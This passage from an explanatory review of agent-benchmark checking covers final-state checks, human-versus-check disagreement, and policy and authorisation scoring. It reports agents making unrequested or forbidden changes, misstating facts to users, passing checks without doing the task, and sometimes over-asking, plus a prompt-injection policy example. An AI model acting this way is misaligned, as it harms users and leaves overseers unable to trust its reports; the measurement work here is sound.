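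A script can accept more solutions if it compares less of the stored state, for example only a cell's computed value and not its formula. But it would then accept a total entered as a fixed number, when the user may have wanted one that updates when the other numbers change. The script can't be right unless the instruction specifies which kind of total is required, and a short request often doesn't.

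Zhu and colleagues also point out that an agent in OSWorld can take extra, harmful actions without affecting its score, because the scripts inspect only the state relevant to the task. An agent that adds the total but also deletes another file in the same folder will pass unless the script checks for that file.

### Thinkingbox

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict version of the whole-final-state design. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. As in τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated user, follows a written policy and changes records with software tools. The check first compares hashes of the final database and a reference copy. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and any difference in the data will almost certainly change it. The check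 then reports which fields or rows don't match. A run fails if the agent creates a duplicate support ticket or changes an unrelated customer's record.

Such a strict comparison is fair only if each task has a single correct end state. Li and colleagues met this condition by leaving out tasks with several defensible resolutions. This prevents many false fails but makes the benchmark less like real office work, where a complaint might justify either a refund or a replacement.

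They also reviewed every task to make sure its check rejects an agent that does nothing. A task that calls for a refusal can meet this condition if refusing changes the stored state. In many of the tasks, the expected state includes a support ticket with a certain status, so an agent that declines a request may still have to record the decision.

For 30 of the tasks, 15 in travel and 15 in banking, a language model also checks whether the agent's final reply meets a requirement that the database can't show. In some travel tasks, for example, the agent must not reveal the company's confidential classification of a hotel. The run passes only if both the reply and the database are correct.

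#### How much a strict comparison catches

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent finished normally and made at least one call that changes data. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit errors. Most of these runs would have looked complete to someone who saw only the reply and the tool calls. Compared with the reference, 78% of the failed runs had a wrong value, 25% were missing a record or change, and 43% had an extra one.

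Many of the runs in the 43% had a wrong value as well as an extra record, so a simpler check on named fields could also have caught them. Because the categories overlap, an agent that creates the right ticket for the wrong customer may count as having both a missing record and an extra one.

The checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) test only whether the requested state exists, so an agent that creates the same record twice still passes. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers audited the requests to change data in about 5,800 runs and found that both duplicates and changes the task hadn't asked for were rare. In the clearest case of an unrequested change, the task was only to read a security token for a GitLab news feed, but agents built on three of the four models tried to replace the token.

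Each task in that audit involves one platform and one session, and the researchers expect side effects to matter more in harder tasks. They also examined the agents' requests rather than the final contents of the databases. Comparing the whole state is probably worth the effort mainly for tasks with many related records, where an agent has more chances to change the wrong one.

### How newer benchmarks test their checks

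*LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use older desktop software, compares application state before and after both successful and failed runs. For tasks on patient records, it accepts only the intended changes to rows or fields. When a run fails, a second test checks whether the agent left the monitored state in an acceptable condition, which usually means unchanged. This distinguishes an agent that gives up before changing a patient's record from one that leaves it half edited. The checks still miss changes to files or records outside the monitored set.

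OSWorld 2.0, which the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released with collaborators in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average (*OSWorld 2.0*, 2026). The check applies them to the final state in any order, so the agent can choose its own route. Most of the web services are copies that the researchers host. The check can request a site's final state as structured data, along with any files the agent uploaded. Model judges determine 11.5% of the total score, on questions such as whether an edited image looks right.

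So many checkpoints make partial credit informative, but they also make the main metric, which counts only complete tasks, more vulnerable to checking errors. Suppose each of 27 checkpoints wrongly rejected 1% of correct results, independently of the others. A flawless run would then pass all of them about 76% of the time (0.99^27). Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but a long checklist still needs very reliable checkpoints.

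To test the checkpoints, the researchers first have a coding agent write tests that run the scoring code on expected solutions. Two people then complete the task independently and judge whether the checkpoints match its purpose. Finally, several strong agents attempt the task, and the researchers read the runs to look for unanticipated solutions.

The researchers look for checks that accept failed attempts or reject successful ones. If a user asks for the shortest walking route and the check reads only the stops along the way, a driving route could pass, so the check must also read the mode of travel. If a check rejects harmless differences in formatting, the researchers loosen the comparison, clarify the instruction or remove the task. This procedure is more demanding than having people verify only the expected answer, because some faults in a check appear only when an agent does something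 odd.

For some tasks, separate checks look for side effects, such as a secret key that the agent publishes along with a code project.

### What the final state leaves out

WebArena's reward function takes every action and state as input, but a final-state check uses only the last state. Two runs that end in the same state therefore get the same result, regardless of what happened earlier.

The final stored state may not show the sequence of the agent's steps. For example, a shop may require its agent to confirm a customer's identity before cancelling an order. An agent that cancels first and confirms afterwards leaves the same order and refund records as one that follows the rule. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) checks each write against the policy when it happens, which is possible because τ²-bench separates tools that read data from tools that write it.

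A check on stored state can also miss information that the agent discloses. If the agent reveals another customer's address in a chat, the address in the database doesn't change. Disclosure by email is easier to detect because the application may store the sent message, but the check still has to read it.

An agent may also do something and then undo it. Suppose it cancels order 1043 by mistake, then restores that order before cancelling 1042. Both orders now have the right status, but the customer may already have received an automatic message about 1043, and the warehouse may have stopped packing it. If the shop's database keeps a history of each order, a comparison of the whole state will fail because of the extra entries, even if the customer is happy with the result. If it keeps no history, all three designs will pass the run.

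Finally, an agent can leave the database correct but describe it wrongly to the user, as with the customer who expects $60 and gets $40. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do this without penalty in 477 of their 507 tasks. The other 30 also check the agent's reply, and the 12 models made 7,200 attempts at them. Of the failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, 838 had no mismatch in the database. If all 838 came from those 30 tasks, a rough estimate is that about 12% of the attempts left the right records but still failed. The rate could be quite different in other tasks, because Li and colleagues checked the reply only where it was essential to the task.

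## How often checks and people disagree

To measure how often checks are wrong, people have to review the same runs and judge for themselves whether each one succeeded. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, April 2025) reports such a review of 1,302 runs on 351 tasks from five benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena, WorkArena++ and AssistantBench, whose tasks are questions that an agent has to research on the open web. Three of the four agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL, attempted tasks from all five benchmarks. The fourth, built on Llama 3.3, did not attempt VisualWebArena tasks because it can't read images. Newer models have since superseded all four.

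Six researchers who study web agents reviewed the runs. For each run, a reviewer saw the user's goal and, at every step, the screenshot, the action and the agent's stated reasoning, then judged whether the actions had achieved the goal. Reviewers could consult the websites and page structure when the screenshots weren't enough, and they discussed ambiguous runs until they settled on a label. Only the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs had a second reviewer, and the two reviewers agreed about success on 89.3% of them.

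### Results for the official checks

Lù and colleagues set aside 51 tasks for development and compared the labels with the benchmarks' own checks on 1,106 runs of the other 300 tasks. Overall, the checks had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, the values used in the earlier worked example. The counts in this table were calculated from the percentages published for each benchmark and agent.

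| Benchmark | Runs | Successes (reviewers) | Passes (checks) | False passes | False fails | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 81 | 17 | 55 | 79.0% | 53.8% |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 79 | 54 | 8 | 33 | 85.2% | 58.2% |
| WorkArena | 64 | 37 | 34 | 0 | 3 | 100.0% | 91.9% |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 52 | 24 | 4 | 32 | 83.3% | 38.5% |
| AssistantBench | 108 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
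| All | 1,106 | 295 | 197 | 32 | 130 | 83.8% | 55.9% |

The reviewers counted 26.7% of the runs as successes, while the checks passed 17.8%. Of the 909 runs that the checks failed, the reviewers judged about one in seven a success. The checks passed only 32 of the 811 runs that the reviewers judged failures, or 3.9%, and there were four times as many false fails as false passes.

AssistantBench has very low precision in the table, but that figure is based on only four passes. WorkArena and WorkArena++ run on the same platform and both have checks that inspect its database, yet recall is 92% on WorkArena and 38% on WorkArena++. The tasks in WorkArena++ are longer and combine several smaller jobs, so a check has more chances to reject a valid variation. Reviewers also have more details to overlook, so some of the 32 apparent false fails may be their mistakes.

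The 53.8% figure for WebArena is also not an estimate for all 812 tasks, because Lù and colleagues drew up to eight tasks from each combination of website and checking method. A method that few WebArena tasks use therefore counts for more in their sample than in the full benchmark.

### A reversed ranking

The checks missed more of some agents' successes than of others', and on WebArena this changed the ranking:

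| Agent | Success rate (reviewers) | Success rate (checks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than GPT-4o and almost as high as Claude on the automatic checks, but the reviewers put it nine points behind GPT-4o and 22 points behind Claude.

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL made only 78 attempts each. Qwen2.5-VL passed the checks on three more runs than GPT-4o, but the reviewers counted seven more successes for GPT-4o. Chance could easily produce either gap. The evidence for a reversal is stronger over all 300 tasks, where the reviewers counted 94 successes for GPT-4o and 67 for Qwen2.5-VL (31.3% against 22.3%), a gap about two and a half times its standard error. Qwen2.5-VL still had the higher success rate on the checks, at 19.5% against 16.3%.

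On WebArena, the checks passed 20 of GPT-4o's runs, while the reviewers counted 33 successes. Even if all 20 passes were correct, the checks' recall for GPT-4o was at most 61%. For Qwen2.5-VL, with 23 passes and 26 successes, recall could have been as high as 88%. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4o more often wrote its answers in full sentences, which exact match penalises, but Lù and colleagues did not test this.

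### The 2026 audit of recorded failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues published an audit of 150 runs that benchmarks had recorded as failures. They took 93 from the AgentRewardBench collection and 57 from public runs of three agents on OSWorld-Verified. They shuffled the failed runs, then drew from each agent in turn within each web benchmark and from each type of application in turn for OSWorld, so no single agent or application dominates the sample.

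Each run received one of four labels. A *genuine failure* is a run that a human grader would also reject, and an *unclear* run lacks the evidence to decide. The other two labels, *false fail* and *broken task*, are for faults in the benchmark. In a broken task, the instruction, the stored answer or the environment made success impossible.

Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, separately labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure, and 30 on which they had agreed. If the two groups agreed, their label was final; otherwise a majority vote decided the label. For the other 46 runs, the final label is the one both models gave.

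| Benchmark | Recorded failures | False fail | Broken task | Wrong verdicts | Unclear | Genuine failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 0 | 18 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 2 | 16 |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 0 | 47 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 2 | 18 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 1 | 23 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% | 5 | 122 |

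The overall rate of 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0) consists of 10.7% false fails and 4.7% broken tasks. In one of the false fails, a WebArena agent had to find which of the top ten posts on a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the check rejected its answer. In one of the broken tasks, an OSWorld agent had to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

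Dong and colleagues count a fail on a broken task as a wrong verdict because the fault is in the benchmark, not the agent. In a narrower sense the verdict is right, since the user still has no battery percentage. Only the 10.7% are false fails as defined earlier. The distinction affects the remedy, because a better check would pass the forum answer but would not fix the battery task.

Finding no errors in a sample of 24 recorded WorkArena failures does not rule out an error rate of 10%. If 14% of WorkArena's recorded failures were wrong, a random sample of 24 would contain no errors with probability 0.86^24, or about 3%. Rates above 14% are therefore hard to reconcile with the result, but lower rates are not. At a rate of 10%, about 8% of samples would contain no errors. The AgentRewardBench labels imply a 10% rate for WorkArena, with 3 successes among 30 recorded failures.

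The two sets of reviewers found similar rates of false fails on the two benchmarks where these were most common. According to the AgentRewardBench labels, 24% of WebArena's recorded failures and 15% of VisualWebArena's were actually successes. Dong and colleagues found 22% and 13%. This agreement suggests that the rates don't depend heavily on one team's judgement, but the runs came from the same collection, so it doesn't show that the rates apply to other agents.

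Every run in the sample had failed the checks, so the audit can't measure false passes. It also can't give the share of real successes that the checks miss, because that requires knowing how many real successes passed.

### How reliable the reviewers are

The comparisons so far treat the reviewers' labels as correct, but reviewers also make mistakes. The two who labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs disagreed on 10.7% of them. They would disagree about that often if each made independent mistakes on about 6% of runs. At this error rate, across all 310 WebArena runs, reviewers would wrongly accept around 10 that the checks had correctly failed. That would explain some of the 55 apparent false fails, but not most. The checks and the reviewers disagreed on 72 of the 310 runs (23%), about twice as often as the two reviewers disagreed with each other.

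This estimate leaves out mistakes that both reviewers would make, for example because neither can see the relevant evidence. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, point out that success can depend on a file or setting that never appears on the screen, and that even people find such runs hard to judge. A check that reads the stored state may be right about these runs when a reviewer is wrong.

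Agreement of around 89% is typical for this kind of work. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled runs by phone agents, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time on whether a run had succeeded.

#### Agreement on hard cases

Percentages like these are hard to compare because they depend on how many of the runs succeeded. If nearly every run in a set is a failure, two reviewers who label most runs "failure" without looking will usually agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would give. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

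The two human groups in Dong and colleagues' audit agreed on 85.6% of the 104 runs, but with their mix of labels they would have agreed on about 65% by chance, so their kappa was only 0.59. The 89.3% agreement in AgentRewardBench corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.78 if both reviewers accepted about 42% of the runs. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators marked desktop runs against a written list of requirements, and kappa was between 0.77 and 0.88 for the three agents.

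About 70% of the 104 runs were included because the two models had disagreed about them, so the sample has far more hard cases than a random one would, and the 0.59 is not a fair measure of how well people agree on ordinary runs. The sample better shows how much the audit's main result depends on who labels the runs. One human group judged 20.2% of the verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%, while GPT-5.5 judged 13.5% wrong and Claude Sonnet 7.7%. The confidence interval around the 15.3% covers only chance variation in which runs were sampled, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

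Reviewers' verdicts also depend on the evidence they see. When Dong and colleagues gave the two models only text, without screenshots, 12 of GPT-5.5's verdicts and 13 of Claude Sonnet's changed. GPT-5.5 found 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. An audit of text logs would therefore probably miss many of a check's errors. They tested only the models, so it's unclear how much removing screenshots would affect people.

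#### The eight disputed successes

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) questions the AgentRewardBench labels more directly. An expert re-examined 30 runs that the original reviewers had labelled as successes and in which the agent had stopped within its step limit, and rejected 8 of them (27%). The paper calls this a false positive rate, but it is not comparable to the false-pass rate used here, because it is a share of labelled successes rather than of failed runs.

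If the same share of the 295 labelled successes were wrong, only about 216 would remain. What this does to the checks' record depends on which runs the reviewers got wrong:

- If the checks had failed all of the disputed runs, then the checks were right about them, and recall would rise from 56% to 76%.
- If the checks had passed the disputed runs as often as other labelled successes, recall would stay at 56%, but precision would fall from 84% to 61%.

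In both cases the true success rate would be 19.6%, slightly above the 17.8% from the checks, so the checks would still understate success. But with 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the disputed share is 14% to 44%, and near the top of that range the checks would overstate success.

The dispute deserves somewhat less weight because it rests on the opinion of one person, who looked only at labelled successes and so could lower the count but never raise it. A fair test would also have included some labelled failures. Still, 8 out of 30 is too many to ignore, and the recall of 55.9% is probably a low estimate.

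#### Mistakes and different standards

Two reviewers can disagree because one missed a detail or because they interpret the user's request differently. A reviewer who missed a detail will usually change the label once someone points it out, but more careful reviewing can't resolve a difference in interpretation.

In one of the eight disputed runs, the original reviewer seems to have missed an error. The task was to open the item whose image was a desktop screenshot. The agent opened a spring mattress listing whose image was a phone screenshot, and the reviewer accepted it. The benchmark's check probably compared the final page's address with a stored one and, if so, correctly failed the run.

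Other disagreements have no clear right answer. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant table through the booking site Resy, and the agent books the right table through OpenTable. Rosset and colleagues would pass this run because they judge whether the agent met the user's main intention, getting a table, and assume that most users would be flexible about the site. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, would fail it because they fail any run that completes the task on a different site from the one named. Neither team would be making a mistake. The user could say whether the booking was acceptable, but benchmark tasks don't have real users to ask.

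Akkil and colleagues found many requests with this problem when they audited WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. One task is to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, though its author only wanted the agent to find one. Another is to search for the latest preprints about quantum computing. Some reviewers might be satisfied once the agent has run the search, while others would expect it to name a paper.

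Rosset and colleagues found that agents ran out of steps in 707 of the 1,302 AgentRewardBench runs, and that reviewers labelled 44 of these as successes. Those 44 labels are also open to doubt. An agent that places the right order and then keeps clicking until its steps run out has arguably done what the user wanted. But if the task was to answer a question, an agent that had the answer on the screen and never reported it has not given the user the answer.

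Akkil and colleagues reworded WebVoyager's tasks and gave each one written criteria for success, including acceptable variations in the answer. With these, their reviewers agreed 95.9% of the time. The tasks and agent differed from those in AgentRewardBench, so the criteria may not account for the whole improvement over its 89.3%. An arbitrary rule can also produce high agreement. If booking a table through OpenTable counts as a failure under the criteria, every reviewer will mark it as one, even if the user would not have minded.

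### Whether checks overstate or understate success

Zhu and colleagues concluded that faults in WebArena's checks inflate agents' scores, while Lù and colleagues concluded that the checks underestimate them. Both can be right, because the checks make errors in both directions. In the 310 WebArena runs, 17 false passes added 5.5 percentage points to the reported success rate, and 55 false fails removed 17.7 points. The checks therefore reported a success rate of 26.1%, while the reviewers found 38.4%. Zhu and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 to 5.2% covers only errors in the agents' favour, and is similar in size to the 5.5 points added by false passes.

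Whether checks overstate or understate an agent's success rate depends partly on how good the agent is. With a recall of 53.8% and a false-pass rate of 8.9% (17 of the 191 failed runs), false passes and missed successes cancel out for an agent with a true success rate of about 16%. The same checks would overstate the score of a weaker agent and understate the score of a stronger one. An agent that does nothing has no successes for a check to miss, so its entire score comes from false passes, as with the idle agent's 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks.

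How often a check passes a failed run also depends on what the agent is trying to do. The false-pass rate in AgentRewardBench comes from agents that were trying to do the task and failed. An agent that misreads a page or clicks the wrong button is unlikely to produce the stored answer or the expected database record by accident. An agent that looks for the easiest way to satisfy the check will find the cases where the check is weakest, so the rate measured on ordinary runs is a poor guide to how often that agent will pass without doing the task. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in April 2026 researchers at Berkeley obtained near-perfect scores on WebArena and most of seven other benchmarks without solving a single task.

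An audit can also find errors in only one direction because it reviews only one kind of verdict. Dong and colleagues reviewed only fail verdicts, so correcting any error they found would raise a score. Akkil and colleagues criticise the makers of the Browser Use agent for a similar procedure. The makers had people correct the runs that an automatic evaluator had marked as "failure" or "unknown", but accepted its successes without review, so the corrections could raise but not lower the agent's WebVoyager score, which was reported as 89%.

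### Why errors are a growing share of failures

As agents improve, there are more successes for a check to miss and fewer genuine failures, so false fails make up a larger share of the recorded failures. If t is the agent's true success rate, R the check's recall and F its false-pass rate, then

share of recorded failures that are false = t(1 − R) / [t(1 − R) + (1 − t)(1 − F)]

The numerator is the share of all runs that are false fails. The second term in the denominator is the share of all runs that the check correctly fails.

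The recall of 53.8% from AgentRewardBench can't be right for current agents on WebArena. At that recall, even a perfect agent would score only 53.8%. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 64.2% on 764 WebArena tasks for an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol, and 72.9% for the same agent with a memory of lessons from earlier attempts. Unless a large share of failed runs pass, recall for the second agent must be at least about 73%. Newer models may be better at giving answers in the form the checks expect, and the mix of tasks also differs from AgentRewardBench's.

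For illustration, suppose that recall is now 85% and the false-pass rate is 5%. Out of 100 runs, the results would be:

| True success rate | Reported success rate | False fails | Correct fails | False share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 3 | 76 | 4% |
| 40% | 37% | 6 | 57 | 10% |
| 60% | 53% | 9 | 38 | 19% |
| 80% | 69% | 12 | 19 | 39% |
| 90% | 77% | 13.5 | 9.5 | 59% |

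The check is equally accurate in every row, but the share of recorded failures that were really successes rises from 4% to 59%. At the two scores that Song and colleagues report, that share would be 31% and 47%. Both are well above the 14% in AgentRewardBench, although the check in this example misses far fewer successes. The exact values depend on the assumed recall, which could change as agents start to succeed at harder tasks. The share would still rise with a different recall, as long as the check misses some successes and its error rates stay roughly constant.

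Broken tasks also make up a larger share of recorded failures as an agent's score rises. If 3 tasks in 100 are impossible, they account for about 4% of the recorded failures of an agent that scores 21%, and about 10% for one that scores 69%.

Nearly every recorded failure of a weak agent is the agent's own mistake, but a third or more of a strong agent's failures may come from a fault in the check or the task. A developer who changes the agent to remove those failures would only train it to satisfy the check. Tasks that several strong agents all fail are a good place to start looking for such faults, because the agents share little besides the task and its check.

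## Runs that pass while breaking rules or causing harm

A check can be right that a run achieved its goal and still miss something the user would want to know. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to create an account named "Green Solutions Inc." in a customer database, and the check tests whether an account with that name exists. The agent creates the account and passes. The pass could hide three kinds of problem:

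- *An unrequested change.* The agent also enters a phone number that it made up, or edits the record of a company with a similar name. The check reads only the fields its author chose.
- *A broken rule.* The company requires agents to ask before they save a new record, and this one didn't ask. The saved record looks the same either way.
- *A false statement.* The agent tells the manager that it has also assigned the account to a colleague, but it hasn't. The claim appears only in the chat, and the check reads the database.

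None of these problems makes the pass a false one, because the manager did get the account. So even a check with perfect precision could pass runs with all three. Comparing the database before and after the run would reveal the phone number. Detecting the other two also requires the agent's actions and messages, and a written list of the rules.

### Completion under policy

*ST-WEBAGENTBENCH* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) scores web agents on whether they follow rules, called policies, as well as whether they achieve their goals. The benchmark has 375 tasks: 197 on the code-hosting site GitLab, 170 in SuiteCRM, a system for customer records, and 8 on WebArena's store-management site. Every task has at least one policy, and the benchmark has 3,057 policy instances, or about eight per task.

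| Type of policy | Instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User consent | 322 | Ask before deleting a customer record |
| Boundary and scope | 1,120 | A sales assistant may not open financial reports |
| Strict execution | 959 | Don't invent a bank account when filing expenses |
| Hierarchy | 152 | Keep new repositories private, even if the user asks for a public one |
| Robustness and security | 386 | Ignore instructions hidden in a "Job Title" field |
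| Error handling | 118 | Report a maintenance pop-up and stop |

The agent receives its policies in writing with every observation. Company policies take priority over the user's preferences, which take priority over the task's instructions.

Fixed code does all the scoring. It first decides whether the agent completed task t, and sets C_t to 1 or 0. It then goes through the agent's actions and messages and counts the violations of each type d, written V_d^t. The score for *completion under policy* is

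CuP_t = C_t × 1[Σ_d V_d^t = 0]

where the last factor is 1 if there were no violations of any type and 0 otherwise. The benchmark reports the average over all tasks. In one SuiteCRM task, for example, the user wants a contact's email preference set to "Invalid", and a company policy forbids deleting any record. An agent that changes the preference but deletes another contact along the way has C_t = 1 and one violation, so it scores 0. An agent that does nothing also scores 0, even if it breaks no rules.

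Levy and colleagues tested three agents. The last column here follows from the other two:

| Agent | Completion | Completion under policy | Completed tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 34% | 20% | 41% |
| WorkArena Legacy | 26% | 15% | 42% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 20% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% | 38% |

The 38% is a share of tasks, not runs, because an agent got credit for a task if any of its three attempts succeeded. A completed task counts as a violation only if no attempt was both complete and free of violations, so the share of completed runs that broke a rule may be higher than 38%. Depending on the agent, only 2 to 5% of tasks were completed without violations in all three attempts.

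Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active policy to 7.1% on tasks with more than five, while plain completion hardly changed. The extra opportunities to break a rule are enough to explain this decline, though Levy and colleagues may be right to suspect that agents are bad at handling many constraints at once. If plain completion was about 24% throughout, three-quarters of the completed tasks with one policy had no violation. Suppose an agent had the same one-in-four chance of breaking each further rule, independently of the others. With six rules, 0.75^6 or 18% of completed tasks would have no violation, and completion under policy would be about 4%, which is lower than the observed 7.1%.

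About 70% of the violations concerned user consent or strict execution. The consent check uses approximate text matching to compare the agent's question with a required message, so it could wrongly flag an agent that asks permission in very different words. The simulated user also approves every request automatically, so an agent that creates a group without asking breaks a rule but does nothing the user would have refused.

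All three agents date from 2024 and used GPT-4o, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *SkillHarness* (2026) applies its rule-based scoring to the GitLab and SuiteCRM tasks. Evidence on newer models comes mostly from agents that call software tools instead of operating web pages. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), 165 of 555 business tasks have at least one explicit prohibition, such as a forbidden action or a record that must not change. The most compliant model, Nemotron Super 3 120B, respected every prohibition in 95.2% of these tasks but ranked 14th of 16 overall. An agent that gives up early has few chances to break a prohibition, so it makes sense to count compliance only in completed tasks, as Levy and colleagues do.

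### Comparing each write with what the user authorised

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 tasks involving email, a calendar and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the request permits, and any other change is a violation, because a list of prohibitions can't cover every unrequested change.

The scoring code works from the log of the agent's tool calls:

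1. It extracts every successful *write*, meaning a call that changed something. It records the tool, the action, the item affected, the fields changed and whether anyone outside the organisation can see the result.
2. It replays the writes in order on a copy of the starting state, then tests the goal conditions on the state that results.
3. It compares each write with the authorised set.

In symbols, the violations are

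W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

where W is the set of writes the agent made and the backslash means "except those in". A_explicit contains the writes that the request permits. A_implicit allows only one piece of bookkeeping, which is to mark an email as read if the agent also does something else with it, such as replying. Because the code examines every write and not just the final state, it flags an agent that cancels the wrong meeting even if the agent later puts the meeting back.

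In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent email about an API timeout. The agent replies to the client, then comments on an open ticket about the same complaint.

| | Goal check | Authorisation check |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the client | Meets the goal condition | In the authorised set |
| Comment on the ticket | Irrelevant to the goal | Not in the authorised set |
| Verdict | Pass | Violation, visible only inside the organisation |

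Four of the 11 models tested added the comment. Some managers would welcome it, while others wouldn't want an agent to write in an incident record without being asked. SABENCH measures whether a write was authorised, not how much harm it did.

#### The 12.8% and the 4.1%

Each of the 11 models attempted every task once, giving 2,211 runs. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have stronger successors. The goal was met in 1,972 runs (89.2%), and 252 of those (12.8%) also contained an unauthorised write.

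Most of the 252 come from 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one, the user wants the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means. These tasks have no goal conditions, so all 495 runs on them count as successes, as would a run in which the agent did nothing. They also have no authorised writes, so the 192 runs in which the agent wrote something count as successes with a violation.

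Excluding the ambiguous tasks, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%, 95% confidence interval 2.2 to 6.4%) contained an unauthorised write. This is the better estimate of how often a run that passes on a clear request also makes an unrequested change. The ambiguous tasks measure how often agents guess when they should ask. Agents guessed in 38.8% of runs on these tasks, although their instructions told them to ask.

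Even 4.1% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary office work, because the researchers built traps into the tasks, such as linked tickets and lookalike emails. The earlier audit of simpler tasks on enterprise platforms found that unrequested changes were rare.

The rate also depends on how strictly one reads a request and how severe a write must be to count. Three people who had not worked on the paper judged 106 possible writes without seeing the code's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78, and 72 of those judgements matched the code's. In the other six, the code had flagged writes that the people considered authorised, so the strict reading probably overcounts somewhat. On the clear tasks, 8.4% of all runs, successful or not, contained an unauthorised write, but only 2.0% contained one that someone outside the organisation could see.

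#### Models with equal goal rates

Models can score almost the same on a goal check but differ greatly in how often they make unauthorised writes. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised writes, at 5.5%, but it was sometimes too cautious. On clear tasks, it stopped to ask an unnecessary question in 17.3% of runs, more often than any other model.

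The researchers also tried telling three models to ask before any write that would leave the organisation or affect an item the user hadn't named. On 115 of the tasks, this reduced the share of GPT-5.4's runs with unauthorised writes from 18.3% to 5.2%, but its goal rate also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%. A benchmark that checked only the goal would show that the instruction made the agent worse. Whether it did depends on how much of a burden it is for the user to answer a question, compared with the harm of an email to the wrong person.

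### Corrupt success on τ-bench

Neither of these benchmarks systematically tests whether what the agent tells the user is true. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, do so for τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. They call a run a *corrupt success* if it passes τ-bench's own check but fails at least one of six further tests:

- *Policy compliance:* the agent's actions follow the company's rules.
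- *Policy faithfulness:* its statements about the rules are true.
- *Data faithfulness:* the prices, times and other details it gives match what its tools returned.
- *Execution consistency:* its claims about what it has done match what it did.
- *Intent adherence:* it respects the customer's stated wishes.
- *Question fulfilment:* it answers the customer's direct questions or explains why it can't.

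Each of the six tests gives 1 or 0, and Cao and colleagues multiply the benchmark's verdict by all six scores, so a small misstatement cancels a success just as a forbidden refund does. GPT-5 judged all six tests. It read the company's policy, the expected outcome and the full conversation, and had to identify the turn where each violation occurred.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Reported success | Success with no violation | Corrupt share of successes |
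|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral scores higher than Kimi by the official check but lower once the violations count.

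In one airline run, a customer complains about a delayed flight and falsely claims to be a Gold member. The agent, built on GPT-5, looks up her profile, which lists her as a regular member, but then transfers her to a human colleague with a note calling her a "Gold member". The run passes because the agent looked up the profile and left the database unchanged, as the task required, but the colleague might give her compensation she isn't entitled to. Another run passes because the Kimi agent rebooks the right flights, even though it tells the customer that one of them leaves at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m.

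#### The manual review

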